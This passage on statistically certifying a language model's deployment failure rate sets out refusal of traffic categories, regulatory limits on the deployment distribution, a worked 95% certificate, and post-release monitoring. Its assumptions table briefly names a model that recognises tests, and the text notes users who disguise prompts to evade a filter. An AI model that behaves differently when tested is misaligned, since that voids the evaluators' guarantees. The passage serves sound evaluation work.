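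Declining uncertain cases can also help under shifts that nobody has measured, but without a guarantee. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certified confidence thresholds for language models that choose among fixed options, with a target error rate of 10%. The certificates hold only for the kinds of input used to set the thresholds. Of 27 tests on shifted inputs, 3 to 5 exceeded the target error rate, compared with 5 to 15 when the confidence score was the probability of the most likely option.

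### Narrowing the permitted use

A developer who refuses part of the traffic removes it from P. Suppose the system in the three-category example declines every prompt in the third category, and a refusal counts as no loss. The largest remaining ratio is 1.241, so 3,000 clean tests bound the deployment risk at 0.00124 instead of 0.004, but 4% of users' prompts get no answer.

The filter does not have to be perfect. If it misses a random tenth of third-category prompts, the ratio for that category falls from 4 to 0.4, and the limit does not change. But users who disguise their prompts to get past the filter may send kinds of prompts that the evaluation never included. If the developer counts every missed prompt as a failure to allow for this, the limit rises by 0.004.

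Restricting use can also make it possible to describe P. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that open-ended conversation with a language model has no empirically warranted deployment distribution. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs gives no reason to expect future inputs to follow it. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the surrounding task, and we cannot identify that process from past conversations. They conclude that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee without a justified link between the tests and future use.

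They accept that assuming a particular distribution of inputs may be defensible for a bounded workflow. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. For example, a hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters controls the letters' format, the staff who submit them and the model version. It therefore has reasons beyond past frequencies to expect next month's letters to resemble last month's.

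OpenAI's results suggest that open-ended chat is more predictable than this argument might imply. In Williams and colleagues' forecasts, the change in conversation openings alone caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. But they also found that rates often varied more within one deployment than between successive ones, and warned that new tools, world events and seasons could change the mix of conversations. Past stability supports a forecast but does not establish the limit on P that a bound needs. Where nobody can justify such a limit, Mukundan and colleagues recommend scenario tests and narrower claims.

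### A worked certificate

Suppose a developer wants to certify that the model in the three-category example will fail on at most one deployment prompt in 1,000 over the next month. Privacy rules let the developer count customers' prompts by category but not show them to graders. Users who have consented supply the test prompts.

The developer decides in advance to run 30,000 tests with the original shares of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and to issue the certificate only if none fails. It also sorts 100,000 recent customer prompts and finds 4,000 in the third category and none outside the three categories. If the model passes every test, the calculation has four parts:

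1. The tests limit R_Q to −ln(0.025)/30,000 ≈ 0.000123, with 97.5% confidence.
2. The counts limit the third category's share of deployment to 0.0415, with 98.75% confidence. The developer allows for growth to 0.05, which gives a ratio of 5. The other two categories cannot exceed ratios of 1/0.70 and 1/0.29, both below 5, so B = 5.
3. The counts also limit the share of prompts outside the three categories to 0.000044, with 98.75% confidence. The developer allows b = 0.0001 and treats all such prompts as failures.
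4. The developer assumes that the failure rate within each category is at most ζ = 0.0002 higher in deployment than in the tests.

Together these give

$$R_P \le b + B\,R_Q + \zeta \le 0.0001 + 5(0.000123) + 0.0002 \approx 0.00092.$$

The three chances of error are 2.5%, 1.25% and 1.25%, so the overall confidence level is 95%. That figure covers sampling error only. The certificate also depends on the following assumptions:

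| Assumption | Support | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent draws with the planned shares | Random sampling, with the pass rule fixed in advance | Many prompts from one template, or repeated attempts until the model passes |
| The model, its instructions, tools and serving software stay the same | A frozen version | Any update, including compression |
| Graders catch every failure, and the definition of failure stays the same | A second review of some passed tests | Missed failures; if graders miss half, the middle term doubles |
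| The third category stays below 5% of deployment and other prompts below 0.01% | The 100,000 sorted prompts | New customers, features or seasonal demand that push a share over its limit |
| Failure rates within categories rise by at most 0.0002 | The developer's judgement that consenting users resemble the others | A model that recognises tests, a new attack, or a change in the right answers |

A single failed test would raise the total to about 0.0012, above the target. *Available Guardrails* calls the chance of obtaining a certificate the certificate's *availability*. A model that fails one test in 100,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000, but the chance drops to 5% for a model that fails one in 10,000. The second model's deployment risk would still be at most 0.0008 under the same assumptions. The developer could obtain the same limit from 6,600 tests without a failure by using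 the shares of 0.591, 0.364 and 0.045, but would have to keep the first category below 0.65 of deployment and the second below 0.40.

After release, the developer can check the mix by continuing to count categories. Saeed and colleagues found that a simple test on the frequencies of predicted labels detected 95–99% of the changes in class mix that other detectors missed. Changes within a category are much harder to detect. In the CLINC experiments, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a change in 2.5% of outcomes only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. The certificate allows a rise of 0.0002, less than a hundredth of that change. To have a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures at that rate, the developer would have to grade about 15,000 customer prompts, which the privacy rules forbid.
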